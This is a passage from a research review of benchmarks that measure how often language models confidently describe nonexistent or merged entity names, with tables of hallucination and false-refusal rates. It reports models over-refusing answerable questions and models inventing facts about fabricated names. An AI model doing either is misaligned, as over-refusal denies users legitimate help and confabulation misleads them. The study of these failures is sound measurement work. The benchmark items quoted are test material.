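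The false refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of questions. On another set of Wikipedia questions, which avoided obscure topics and asked for at least a paragraph, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 22.7 percent. Neither 83.1 nor 22.7 percent is the model's general false refusal rate. Comparing either figure with its refusal rate for merged entities is also risky, because a request to describe an animal is very different from a question about who played the flute on a song.

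Jung and Gonen reduce this problem by asking the same four types of question, about existence, meaning, date and place, for both made-up concepts and common real ones. An ideal model would refuse every question about the made-up concepts and none about the common ones. Many of the eight models they compared were fairly selective, refusing often on made-up concepts and rarely on common ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which refused most often on made-up concepts, also tended to refuse more often on common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that these three models' good results may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

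However, some refusals on common concepts may be good answers. "Presume" made up a larger share of refusals for common concepts than for made-up ones. If a user asks where a well-known scientific idea was discovered, a model may be right to reply that it has no single place of discovery. Counting such replies as refusals would make the model look more cautious than it is.

A stricter comparison uses pairs of questions that differ only in the name. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested models on 128 such pairs. In one pair, the questions are who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The researchers report the share of questions about invented things that a model refuses, which should be high, and the share of questions about real things that it refuses, which should be low.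 The second share is the same as the false refusal rate, though they use another name for it.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses two versions of each multiple-choice question about Arctic science, both with an option to abstain. One version includes the correct answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one, so that abstaining is the only correct response. Eight models answered both versions of 194 questions three times each, giving 9,312 responses. Because the question is the same in both versions, a model that abstains equally often in each is not detecting whether the correct answer is there.

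Some researchers combine the two kinds of error into a single score. Itai and colleagues note that AbstentionBench, a benchmark covering many sorts of unanswerable question, uses precision and F1 to account for excessive refusal. Precision is the share of a model's refusals that were warranted, and F1 is an average of precision and the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. However, F1 depends on the mix of questions. If half of them are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If 90 percent are unanswerable, the same useless model has an F1 of 0.95. Reporting separate refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions avoids this problem, because both rates would be 100 percent whatever the mix.

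## How often do models invent facts about merged entities?

Published failure rates on merged entities range from about 7 to about 95 percent, depending on the model and the test. Nearly all of these rates are for models from 2024 and 2025. No such rates are known for the leading models of late 2026, and the closest figures for those models come from questions about real facts.

### Thirteen models from 2024

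Bang and colleagues asked 13 chat models about both merged and wholly invented names. The table gives the average false acceptance rates in percent, starting with the model that accepted the fewest merged names.

| Model | All merged names | Medicines | Animals | Plants | Bacteria | Wholly invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 28.8 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
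| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7 | 18.5 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 57.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48.1 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 0 (by hand) | 70.5 | 76.6 | 87.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 10.8 | 61.9 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0 | 0 (by hand) | 78.0 | 76.1 | 89.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5 | 37.6 | 44.7 | 90.3 | 85.2 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 21.8 | 68.2 | 82.1 | 91.4 | 18.7 |
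| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 41.8 | 67.9 | 74.0 | 83.8 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1 | 27.6 | 59.1 | 93.0 | 96.6 | 10.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.9 | 95.7 | 73.6 | 96.3 | 97.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 78.0 |

Nine of the 13 models accepted more than half of the merged names as real. GPT-4o, one of the leading models of its day, accepted about two in three made-up animals and about nine in ten made-up bacteria.

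The rate varied widely by subject. Excluding the two Gemma models, which would not discuss medicines at all, the average was 34 percent for medicines, 50 percent for animals, 70 percent for plants and 76 percent for bacteria. Bacteria had the highest rate for ten of the 13 models, and plants for the other three. Mistral Nemo, however, accepted almost all of the medicines and did better on animals.

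A model's overall average can therefore differ greatly from its rates for particular kinds of entity. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 10.8 percent of the medicines and 93.6 percent of the bacteria, while its average was 60.5 percent. Among the 11 models other than Gemma, it was third best on medicines and eighth best on bacteria.

The low rates for medicines may come partly from training models to be careful with medical questions. This caution would be a milder form of Gemma's behaviour. Bang and colleagues did not ask the models to describe real medicines in the same way, so their results cannot separate caution from an ability to spot made-up names.

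### Merged names and wholly invented names

All 13 models accepted merged names more often than wholly invented ones, on average 57.9 percent of the time compared with 24.3 percent. Claude 3 Haiku had the widest gap, accepting 69.1 percent of merged names and 10.4 percent of invented ones. The two Mistral models accepted most names of either kind.

The table in Bang and colleagues' preprint shows that false acceptance was lower for the wholly invented names in every model. In one sentence they write that it was generally higher, but this must be a slip, because they conclude in the same sentence that models are more cautious about those names.

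Models that did well on one kind of name tended to do well on the other. Bang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, and got 0.59. For the 13 models, this means that 62 of the 78 possible pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

The two sets differ in subject as well as in how the names were made, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of merging. The merged names are for species and medicines, while the wholly invented ones are for businesses, events and product brands. A model might describe an unknown plant more readily than an unknown café, regardless of how each name was made.

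Medicines offer a rough check, since their names are brands too. The 11 models other than Gemma accepted an average of 34 percent of merged medicines and 25 percent of wholly invented names, a much smaller gap than for species. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer of the merged medicines than of the invented names. Medical caution may explain some of this, but most of the overall gap comes from Latin species names. A better test would compare *Penapis lusitanica* with a wholly invented Latin name for an animal. Neither *HalluLens* nor *PHANTOMBENCH* makes that comparison.

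### PHANTOMBENCH and its 21 models

Jung and Gonen tested six small open models on their full benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average hallucination rate, 7.3 percent, followed by Qwen 2.5 7B at 9.1 percent, Qwen 3 8B at 10.3 percent and Gemma 2 9B at 16.5 percent. The rate was 33.9 percent for Mistral 7B and 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

When Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B what made-up names meant, its hallucination rate was at least 72 percent for each of the 17 sets of names, whatever the subject. Gemma 2 9B, an older model in the same family, hallucinated less than a quarter as often, so a later release can hallucinate much more than an earlier one.

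Jung and Gonen tested the other models on two smaller sets, one of 1,060 technical terms and one of 1,200 names of events, creative works and places. The averages below give equal weight to questions about existence, meaning, date and place.

| Model | Hallucination rate, terms (%) | Hallucination rate, entities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 5.1 |
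| Gemma 2 9B | 13.1 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.8 | 33.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.2 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 44.6 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.8 | 74.0 |

The two Gemini models, the only proprietary ones in the study, did worse than several much smaller open models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on terms than on entities. When Jung and Gonen asked it directly whether a made-up thing existed, it failed on 2.8 percent of terms and 29.3 percent of entities.

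The hardest subject varied between models. Asked what made-up names meant, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 38 percent of those based on diseases and 5 percent of those based on festivals. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 18 percent and 33 percent. A benchmark's choice of subjects could therefore change which of the two models does better.

Four of the models also appear in *HalluLens*, where their rates were much higher. The last column below covers only *PHANTOMBENCH* questions about meaning, such as "What does X refer to?", which are most like the requests for a description in *HalluLens*.

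| Model | HalluLens, merged names (%) | PHANTOMBENCH, all questions (%) | PHANTOMBENCH, meaning only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 7.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 16.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 33.9 | 50.5 |

The type of question accounts for only part of the difference. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted almost two thirds of the merged names in *HalluLens* but hallucinated on only 11 percent of the *PHANTOMBENCH* questions about meaning. The subjects probably matter, since three quarters of the merged names in *HalluLens* are Latin species names. *PHANTOMBENCH* also counts some answers as refusals that *HalluLens* would count as acceptances, and some of its event names are clumsy enough to arouse suspicion.

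### Do larger models do better?

Larger models usually know more and follow instructions better, which might also help them notice unfamiliar names. Bang and colleagues conclude that larger models in the same family generally do better, with exceptions. The larger model did better in the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Claude 3 pairs, and slightly worse in the Gemma 2 pair. Among the three Llama 3.1 models, the false acceptance rate rose from 19.8 percent at 8 billion parameters to 40.7 percent at 70 billion, then fell to 11.5 percent at 405 billion.

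General caution helps explain the rise from 8B to 70B, because the 8B model refused far more of the answerable questions about Wikipedia pages. It does not explain the fall from 70B to 405B, because those two models refused similar shares of the answerable questions (52.0 and 56.8 percent) and answered similar shares correctly (30.1 and 31.6 percent). The 405B model was much better at refusing when the thing did not exist.

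Two models of the same size can also differ widely. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 66.9 percent of merged names, 26 points more than Llama 3.1 70B. That difference is larger than the one between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so size is evidently not the only factor. The later release was more useful on answerable questions, though, refusing only 20.0 percent of them and answering 39.8 percent correctly.

Jung and Gonen tested five sizes of Qwen 3. Averaged over terms and entities, the hallucination rate fell from 21.4 percent for the 1.7B model to 13.2 percent for the 4B, 8.9 percent for the 8B and 7.0 percent for the 14B, then rose to 18.3 percent for the 32B. The rise was steepest for questions about the locations of made-up events or places, from 16.1 percent for the 14B model to 43.1 percent for the 32B. Llama 3's rate also rose with size, from 8.2 percent for the 8B model to 21.7 percent for the 70B.

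Jung and Gonen's figures support their conclusion that greater capacity does not guarantee fewer hallucinations, but do not show that size itself causes the increase. Developers may tune the models in a family differently, and only one model in each family shows the rise. Jung and Gonen also did not test the larger Qwen and Llama models on common real concepts, so it is unclear whether these models are worse at telling real concepts from made-up ones or refuse less often in general. The 405B result in *HalluLens* is another reason not to assume that the increase would continue.

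### Does reasoning help?

Jung and Gonen found higher hallucination rates for the two models they class as reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, even though working through a question before answering could give a model a chance to notice that a name is unfamiliar. DeepSeek-R1 32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason like its much larger R1. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS was right about nearly every made-up term when asked whether it existed, but hallucinated on almost three quarters of them when asked where they came from.

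This comparison is weak evidence that reasoning is the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Gemma 3 12B did worse than either of them without writing out its reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, did considerably better. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after reasoning training. Jung and Gonen did not run this test on DeepSeek-R1 32B, but they cite AbstentionBench, which found that such training made models worse at refusing a broad range of unanswerable questions.

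Jung and Gonen also compared low and medium effort on GPT-OSS. The hallucination rate among finished answers was lower at medium effort for all eight combinations of question type and dataset. The average fell from 46.6 percent to 29.4 percent for terms, and from 50.7 percent to 41.8 percent for entities. However, these rates exclude the many answers the model never finished at medium effort.

More reasoning appears to have helped GPT-OSS on questions that asked what a made-up term meant, even if every unfinished answer is counted as a hallucination. At low effort, it finished nearly every answer and hallucinated on 54.7 percent of all questions. At medium effort, it finished 80.5 percent of its answers, and 41.0 percent of those were hallucinations, which is 33.0 percent of all questions. Counting the unfinished answers as hallucinations raises that total to 52.5 percent, still slightly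 below the low-effort figure.

The same calculation is inconclusive for the other seven combinations because too many answers are missing. At high effort, GPT-OSS finished at most 27 percent of its answers, and Jung and Gonen did not report hallucination rates for that setting. A higher output limit would have made the comparison much more useful.

### Does specialist training help?

A medical model should have learned more real medical terms than a general one, which might make it better at rejecting false ones. Jung and Gonen tested this by comparing three medical models with the general models they were built from.

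MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3 4B, was the only specialised model that improved on its original. It hallucinated on 47.2 percent of questions about made-up medical terms, against 90.1 percent for Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B, a biomedical model based on Mistral 7B, did worse than the original, at 76.0 percent against 66.8 percent. The legal model SaulLM 7B worsened the most, hallucinating on 89.7 percent of questions about made-up legal terms, against 63.8 percent for Mistral 7B.

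MedGemma improved a lot, but it started from a very high hallucination rate and still hallucinated on almost half of the questions. Jung and Gonen did not test these models on real medical and legal terms, so MedGemma may have become better at recognising false terms or just more cautious about all terms.

SaulLM's result doesn't show that legal knowledge causes hallucination, either. Developers of specialist models also repeat or replace some of the tuning that teaches a model how to answer, which may have weakened the models' tendency to refuse. The cause may matter less to someone choosing a model than the fact that all three specialists often hallucinated about made-up terms from their own fields, where users might reasonably trust them most.

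### The models of late 2026

We know of no results on merged entities for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon or closely related models. The developers may have run such tests, and some may have published the results inside longer documents. The hallucination figures that are easy to find measure other things.

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tested for factual errors, for a separate category it calls input hallucinations, and for resistance to false premises. The false-premise test is the closest to a test of merged entities, though its questions may name only real things. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but this claim is also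 about hallucination in general.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with 270 coding requests that were impossible or referred to things that do not exist. All 17 models treated 11 of the requests as valid.

The most systematic figures for current models come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but its questions concern real facts in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which describes the original test, a language model wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The original had 6,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 3,000 for the current version. Each question has a correct answer, so a model should refuse only when it does not know it.

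Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. In autumn 2026, it was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm also reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

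Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 69 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly. It answered 68 percent of all the questions correctly, the highest share of any model on the test. Its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46. It must therefore have answered about 22 percent wrongly, out of the 32 percent it did not get right.

A model can give the most correct answers and also guess often. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly. Fable 5.1 gave about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the highest net score,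 but Argon had a lower hallucination rate than Carbon.

These rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The September figures are not directly comparable with the later ones, because in October Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy.

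How often a model hallucinates about real facts is a poor guide to how often it will do so about merged entities. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave a hallucination rate of 88 percent for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the original version of the test. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, the same two models hallucinated on only 23 percent and 28 percent of questions about made-up things, averaged over terms and entities. One possible reason is that a question about an obscure fact often names something the model knows, which may encourage it to guess. A merged name can be unfamiliar as a whole. Llama 3.1 405B did well on both kinds of question, so the two abilities may still be related. But the rates on real facts for Gemini 4 Argon (4 percent) and GPT-6.2 Astra (59 percent) are weak evidence of how those models would respond to *Penapis lusitanica*.

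## Which names and which questions draw out the most invention?

A model can reject a made-up name when asked one question but describe it as something real when asked another. The table shows hallucination rates, in percent, by type of question for the six models that Jung and Gonen tested on all of *PHANTOMBENCH*.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
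| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

The question "Is 'Battle for Wagner' a real event?" leaves open whether the battle happened, while the other three types of question presuppose that it did. All six models did worse on questions about meaning than on questions about existence. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to make things up when a question presupposes that its subject exists.

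The gap was widest for GPT-OSS 20B at low reasoning effort. It seldom accepted a made-up term when asked whether the term existed, but it often invented a place of origin for it. For more than two thirds of the terms, the model must have declined to confirm that the term existed and also given an answer that treated it as real. In those cases, it can't have failed because it was completely unable to tell that something was wrong with the name.

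Presupposition doesn't explain everything, though. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on questions about existence than on questions about dates and places, even though the latter take existence for granted. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on about 29 percent of made-up entities whether the question was about existence or meaning. The wording may matter too, because "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" suggests doubt and could make a model more likely to answer "no".

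Presupposition also affects answers about real things. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports how accurately models handled false claims at five levels of presupposition. At low effort, GPT-OSS 20B was right 78.3 percent of the time at the lowest level and 26.0 percent at the highest. Between the same levels, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 74.7 to 36.5 percent without reasoning and from 80.0 to 55.2 percent with it. Reasoning helped most at the highest level but did not remove the effect.

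### Loose questions and tight ones

Models do worse on questions about meaning than on questions about dates. Both kinds of question presuppose that the thing exists, so something else must explain the difference. Jung and Gonen suggest that the explanation is how tightly the question constrains the answer. A question about a date calls for a date, while many different sentences could pass as an explanation of a term.

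They also asked three looser kinds of question about the 1,060 terms. Etymology questions include "What is the Greek or Latin root of the term 'X'?", application questions include "What problem was 'X' specifically designed to solve?", and relation questions include "Which theory serves as the foundation for 'X'?" Models did worse on all three kinds than on questions about dates and places, as the explanation predicts.

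However, these questions differ from the others in more than looseness. "What is the fundamental difference between 'X' and its predecessor?" presupposes that X exists and that something came before it, but a model can truthfully answer a question about Greek or Latin roots from the parts of the name. The first half of "entermolecule", for instance, comes from a Greek word for the intestine.

The scoring may also favour questions about dates and places, because a reply that a made-up term has no particular date of origin can count as a refusal. A question about meaning is harder to avoid this way.

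Results for individual models support the idea that tight questions are safer when they are about terms, but not when they are about entities. On the smaller set of terms, nine of the ten models did worst on questions about meaning, one of the four basic types. On the set of entities, which are mostly events, six of the ten did worst on questions about place. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, hallucinated on 28.6 percent of questions about what an entity was, 33.3 percent of those about its date and 36.2 percent of those about its place, the reverse of the order we would expect if tight questions were always safer.

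One possible reason is that an event's name often contains a place. Asked where the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" was held, a model can answer "Melbourne". But elections don't fit this idea well, because their names usually contain a place too, yet Qwen 3 8B hallucinated a location for only 10 percent of made-up elections, compared with 34 percent of made-up festivals. Some of the election names may have been easier to recognize as made up because they combined places that don't belong together, such as "Polish Amarante municipal election", which refers to a town in Portugal.

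The kind of name also made a large difference. When Jung and Gonen asked what medical terms meant, the six models hallucinated on an average of 47 percent of terms based on the names of diseases, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". The average was 22 percent for another medical set, which included "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea", and all six models hallucinated less on that set. Names made from whole, familiar words may be easier to explain than blended ones, but the sets also differ in subject, and models may be less likely to invent meanings for anything that sounds like a drug.

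### Two hundred bacteria that do not exist

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 invented names, all of bacteria but made in four different ways, with 50 of each kind. This test, from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, is the source of *Pseudobacterium imaginarius*. The examples below come from the paper and from a web page about the test, Münch, Safaei and colleagues' *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*.

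| Recipe | Examples |
|---|---|
| Two English words | "Amber Field", "Blue Apple" |
| Two Latin or Latin-looking words | *Solispira lumina*, *Corpus magnum* |
| Real genus, invented species name | *Mycobacterium ferrum*, *Escherichia phantasmus* |
| Invented genus, real species name | *Temporibacter coli*, *Pseudobacterium coli* |

None of these methods of making names combines a real genus with another organism's real species name, as *Penapis lusitanica* does. The names with one real half are the closest to merged entities.

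The models did not have to describe the bacteria. They had to choose a label for how much is known about each one, and Münch and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt:

- Template 1 offers "limited", "moderate" and "extensive", with a short definition of each. It has no option for an unknown species.
- Template 2 adds "NA" and tells the model to use it if the species is not real or if there is no information about it.
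- Template 3 keeps "NA" and defines the other labels in detail. "Limited", for instance, covers species with fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence.

Any label other than "NA" counts as a hallucination. The project's web page also has a score based on how much knowledge a model claims. It gives 3 points for "NA" or a refusal, 2 for "limited", 1 for "moderate" and 0 for "extensive", then averages the points over all questions. A model that answered "NA" for 150 names, "limited" for 30, "moderate" for 15 and "extensive" for 5 would score (450 + 60 + 15 + 0) ÷ 200, or about 2.6 out of 3, and have a hallucination rate of 25 percent. The two measures can differ widely, since a model that answered "limited" every time would score 2 out of 3 with a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

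Münch and colleagues used template 3 to test 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. Of the 11,399 answers, 66 percent were "NA", 33.6 percent were hallucinations, and the rest failed for technical reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano had the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.5 percent. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5 percent of the names, and xAI's Grok 4 rejected 96 percent. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest hallucination rate, at 92 percent. Many of the errors were modest claims, and if only "moderate" and "extensive" count as hallucinations, the worst rate falls to about 65 percent.

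GPT-5 nano's result may partly reflect a general tendency not to answer. When Münch and colleagues asked 22 models about 3,884 real species, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the others, though they may have lacked the information in some of those cases.

The wording of the prompt affected a weak model far more than strong ones. Llama 3 8B misclassified 98 percent of the invented names with template 1, 97.5 percent with template 2, which allowed the answer "NA", and 74 percent with template 3, which included detailed definitions. The paper gives rates of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 percent for larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

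The 1.5 percent is puzzling, because template 1 has no correct option for an invented species. The models may have refused instead of choosing a label from the list, or the scoring may have been more lenient for that template. The 0 percent is odd too, since the best of the 57 models had a rate of 0.5 percent with the same template. Relying on small differences between the best models would be unwise.

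The most relevant comparison is between the four recipes. Münch and colleagues chart each model's results by recipe, but in the text they give no figures for the recipes and do not discuss which was hardest. The overall rates can hide large differences between recipes. For example, a model would have a hallucination rate of 50 percent if it rejected every name made of two English words or two Latin words and accepted every name with a real half. It would have the same rate if it accepted half the names of each kind.

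### Rating knowledge and describing a species

The average hallucination rate of 33.6 percent is less than half the 76 percent that Bang and colleagues found for merged bacteria in *HalluLens*. The tests used different models, names and kinds of request, and there are several reasons why asking for a rating might produce fewer failures than asking for a description.

A rating question is about the model's knowledge. Asking whether a thing exists is similar in this respect, and it too produced fewer failures than asking what the thing means. Templates 2 and 3 also mention that the species might not be real. By contrast, "Can you describe the animal known as ...?" presupposes that the animal exists and can be described.

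The length of the answer may matter as well. A rating is a single word, while a description usually begins by saying what the thing is, and a model that has started with "*Temporibacter coli* is a species of" is likely to continue describing it as if it were real.

There is also reason to expect more failures from ratings, because an answer of "limited" counts as a hallucination even though it contains no invented fact about the species. The prompts are somewhat ambiguous about whose knowledge the model should rate. According to MicrobeLLM, an online guide to the prompts, template 1 measures how much scientific knowledge is available about a species. A model could reasonably infer that little is available about a species it has never come across.

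Münch and colleagues did not ask the models to describe the 200 invented bacteria, so their results don't show how often a model that answers "NA" would invent a description if asked. GPT-OSS's answers about made-up terms suggest this could happen often. For real species, accuracy was somewhat higher when the ratings were higher. Models assigned traits such as cell shape with an average balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible answers) of 72.6 percent for species they rated "limited", 76.2 percent for "moderate" and 79.7 percent for "extensive".

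### Facts that follow a pattern

The kind of fact a question asks for can affect how often a model invents an answer, even when every name is equally unfamiliar. Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested this with a dataset, SyntHal. It covers 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country, with 200 made-up subjects for each. A program assembled the subjects' names from lists of first names, surnames and other parts that ChatGPT had generated, so the subjects are closer to wholly invented entities than to merged ones.

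Lu and colleagues contrast two questions about things that do not exist, "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" and "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" They hypothesize that a model is more likely to invent an answer about Tedoso Hall because of how it stores facts about real landmarks and companies.

A model represents a name internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. For some relations, one simple rule turns the vector for almost any subject into roughly the right vector for the answer. The rule is an affine map, which multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

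ô = W s + b

Here s is the vector for the subject, such as a real landmark, and ô is the predicted vector for the answer, such as the landmark's country. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject in the relation. Lu and colleagues estimated W and b from three quarters of a collection of real facts and tested them on the rest. They took s from a middle layer of the model and the true answer's vector, o, from a layer near the end.

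Their linearity score is the average, over the facts they had set aside, of:

Δcos = cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score therefore measures how much closer the rule's result is to the answer than the subject's own vector was. If the cosine is 0.1 before applying the rule and 0.9 after, the score for that fact is 0.8. In the example, the relation between landmarks and countries scores 0.94, and the one between companies and chief executives scores 0.62.

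The rule works on any vector, including one for a landmark that does not exist. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can therefore name a country for Tedoso Hall without having stored anything about it, and that this makes the lack of stored information harder to detect. Chief executives follow less of a pattern, so a model has to store each company's separately. When it finds nothing stored for Dalete Systems, it is more likely to refuse to answer.

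To test this, they compared each relation's linearity, measured on real facts, with its hallucination rate on made-up subjects. The two were positively correlated in all four main models. The table also shows how the average hallucination rate changed with the general instruction before the question.

| Model | Correlation with linearity | "Answer with a single short phrase" (%) | No instruction (%) | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure (%) |
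|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0 | 26.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1 | 27.2 | 0 |

The correlations in the table come from the main test, in which the models were asked for a short phrase. By the usual calculation of squaring the correlation, linearity accounts for 34 to 70 percent of the variation among relations, depending on the model. Each figure is imprecise because it is based on only 15 relations. For Gemma, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, used only six relations and a simpler rule, and reported correlations of 0.78 to 0.82.

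The instruction mattered more than any of this. Asking for a short phrase more than tripled Qwen's hallucination rate, and allowing the models to say "I don't know" almost eliminated hallucination in all four. But the last column covers only made-up subjects, so it doesn't show whether the models also refused more questions about real subjects.

When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were more often right for relations with high linearity. The same regularity that helps a model learn which countries real landmarks are in may lead it to name a country for the made-up Tedoso Hall.

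### Is linearity the cause?

The evidence is correlational. Lu and colleagues did not alter a model's internal representation of a relation to see whether it then hallucinated more or less. They did check several other explanations:

- **Length.** Across the four models together, the correlation was still about 0.68 after they allowed for the length of the question or the name.
- **Appearance of the names.** Gemini 2.5 Flash rated all 3,000 names on five scales, including how real and how fictional they looked. Allowing for any one of these ratings left a correlation of 0.67 to 0.70.
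- **A single unusual relation.** The correlation stayed positive in every model whichever relation they removed.
- **The instruction.** With no instruction, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.80 for three models. Llama hallucinated too rarely for the test to work, as did all four when told to admit ignorance.
- **Real things with the same name.** A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes such as "Captain Lake".
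- **The range of possible answers.** Linearity remained a significant predictor with five of six ways of allowing for this, but not with the sixth.

The last check leaves open a serious rival explanation, that models invent more when a question has few common answers. A model can easily guess a continent or a sport because there are few to choose from, whereas almost any name could belong to somebody's father. Relations with few common answers may also be easier to capture with a single rule. The sixth method used the effective number of answers, which gives common answers more weight than rare ones. This number and the differences between models together accounted for 61.4 percent of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raised this only to 64.6 percent, and its contribution was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). With 15 relations, it is hard to separate the effects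 of two properties that tend to occur together.

A model may also refuse some questions for reasons unrelated to how it stores facts. One sample question is "Who is Emily Brown's father?" Many real people have that name, and a model might refuse because it can't tell which one the user means or because the question seems to intrude on someone's privacy. The first version of the paper classes fathers' names as one of its least linear relations, so such refusals would strengthen the correlation. Removing one relation at a time would not fully rule this out, because SyntHal also asks about mothers.

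Jung and Gonen's explanation links invention to questions that allow many answers, but in SyntHal a question with few likely answers, such as which continent a landmark is on, may be the easiest to get wrong. Both results would make sense if invention depends on how easily a model can produce a plausible answer without knowing anything about the particular thing. A model can build a meaning for "hemophilia lymphoma" from the two words and pick a country for Tedoso Hall from a short list, but neither method would give it the name of Dalete Systems' chief executive.

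## What happens inside a model when it meets a name it does not know?

A model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer as if the name were familiar, as GPT-OSS 20B seems to have done with many made-up terms. Some researchers have looked inside models for the signal that indicates whether a name is familiar. They study entity recognition, the process by which a model identifies a name as one it has facts about.

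### Reading and changing internal vectors

A model represents each token as a vector, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. By the middle layers, the vector for the last token of "Michael Jordan" can carry information about basketball as well as spelling. This information is hard to read because each number in the vector contributes to many unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that makes the vectors easier to read. Researchers train it to rebuild each vector by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

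x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

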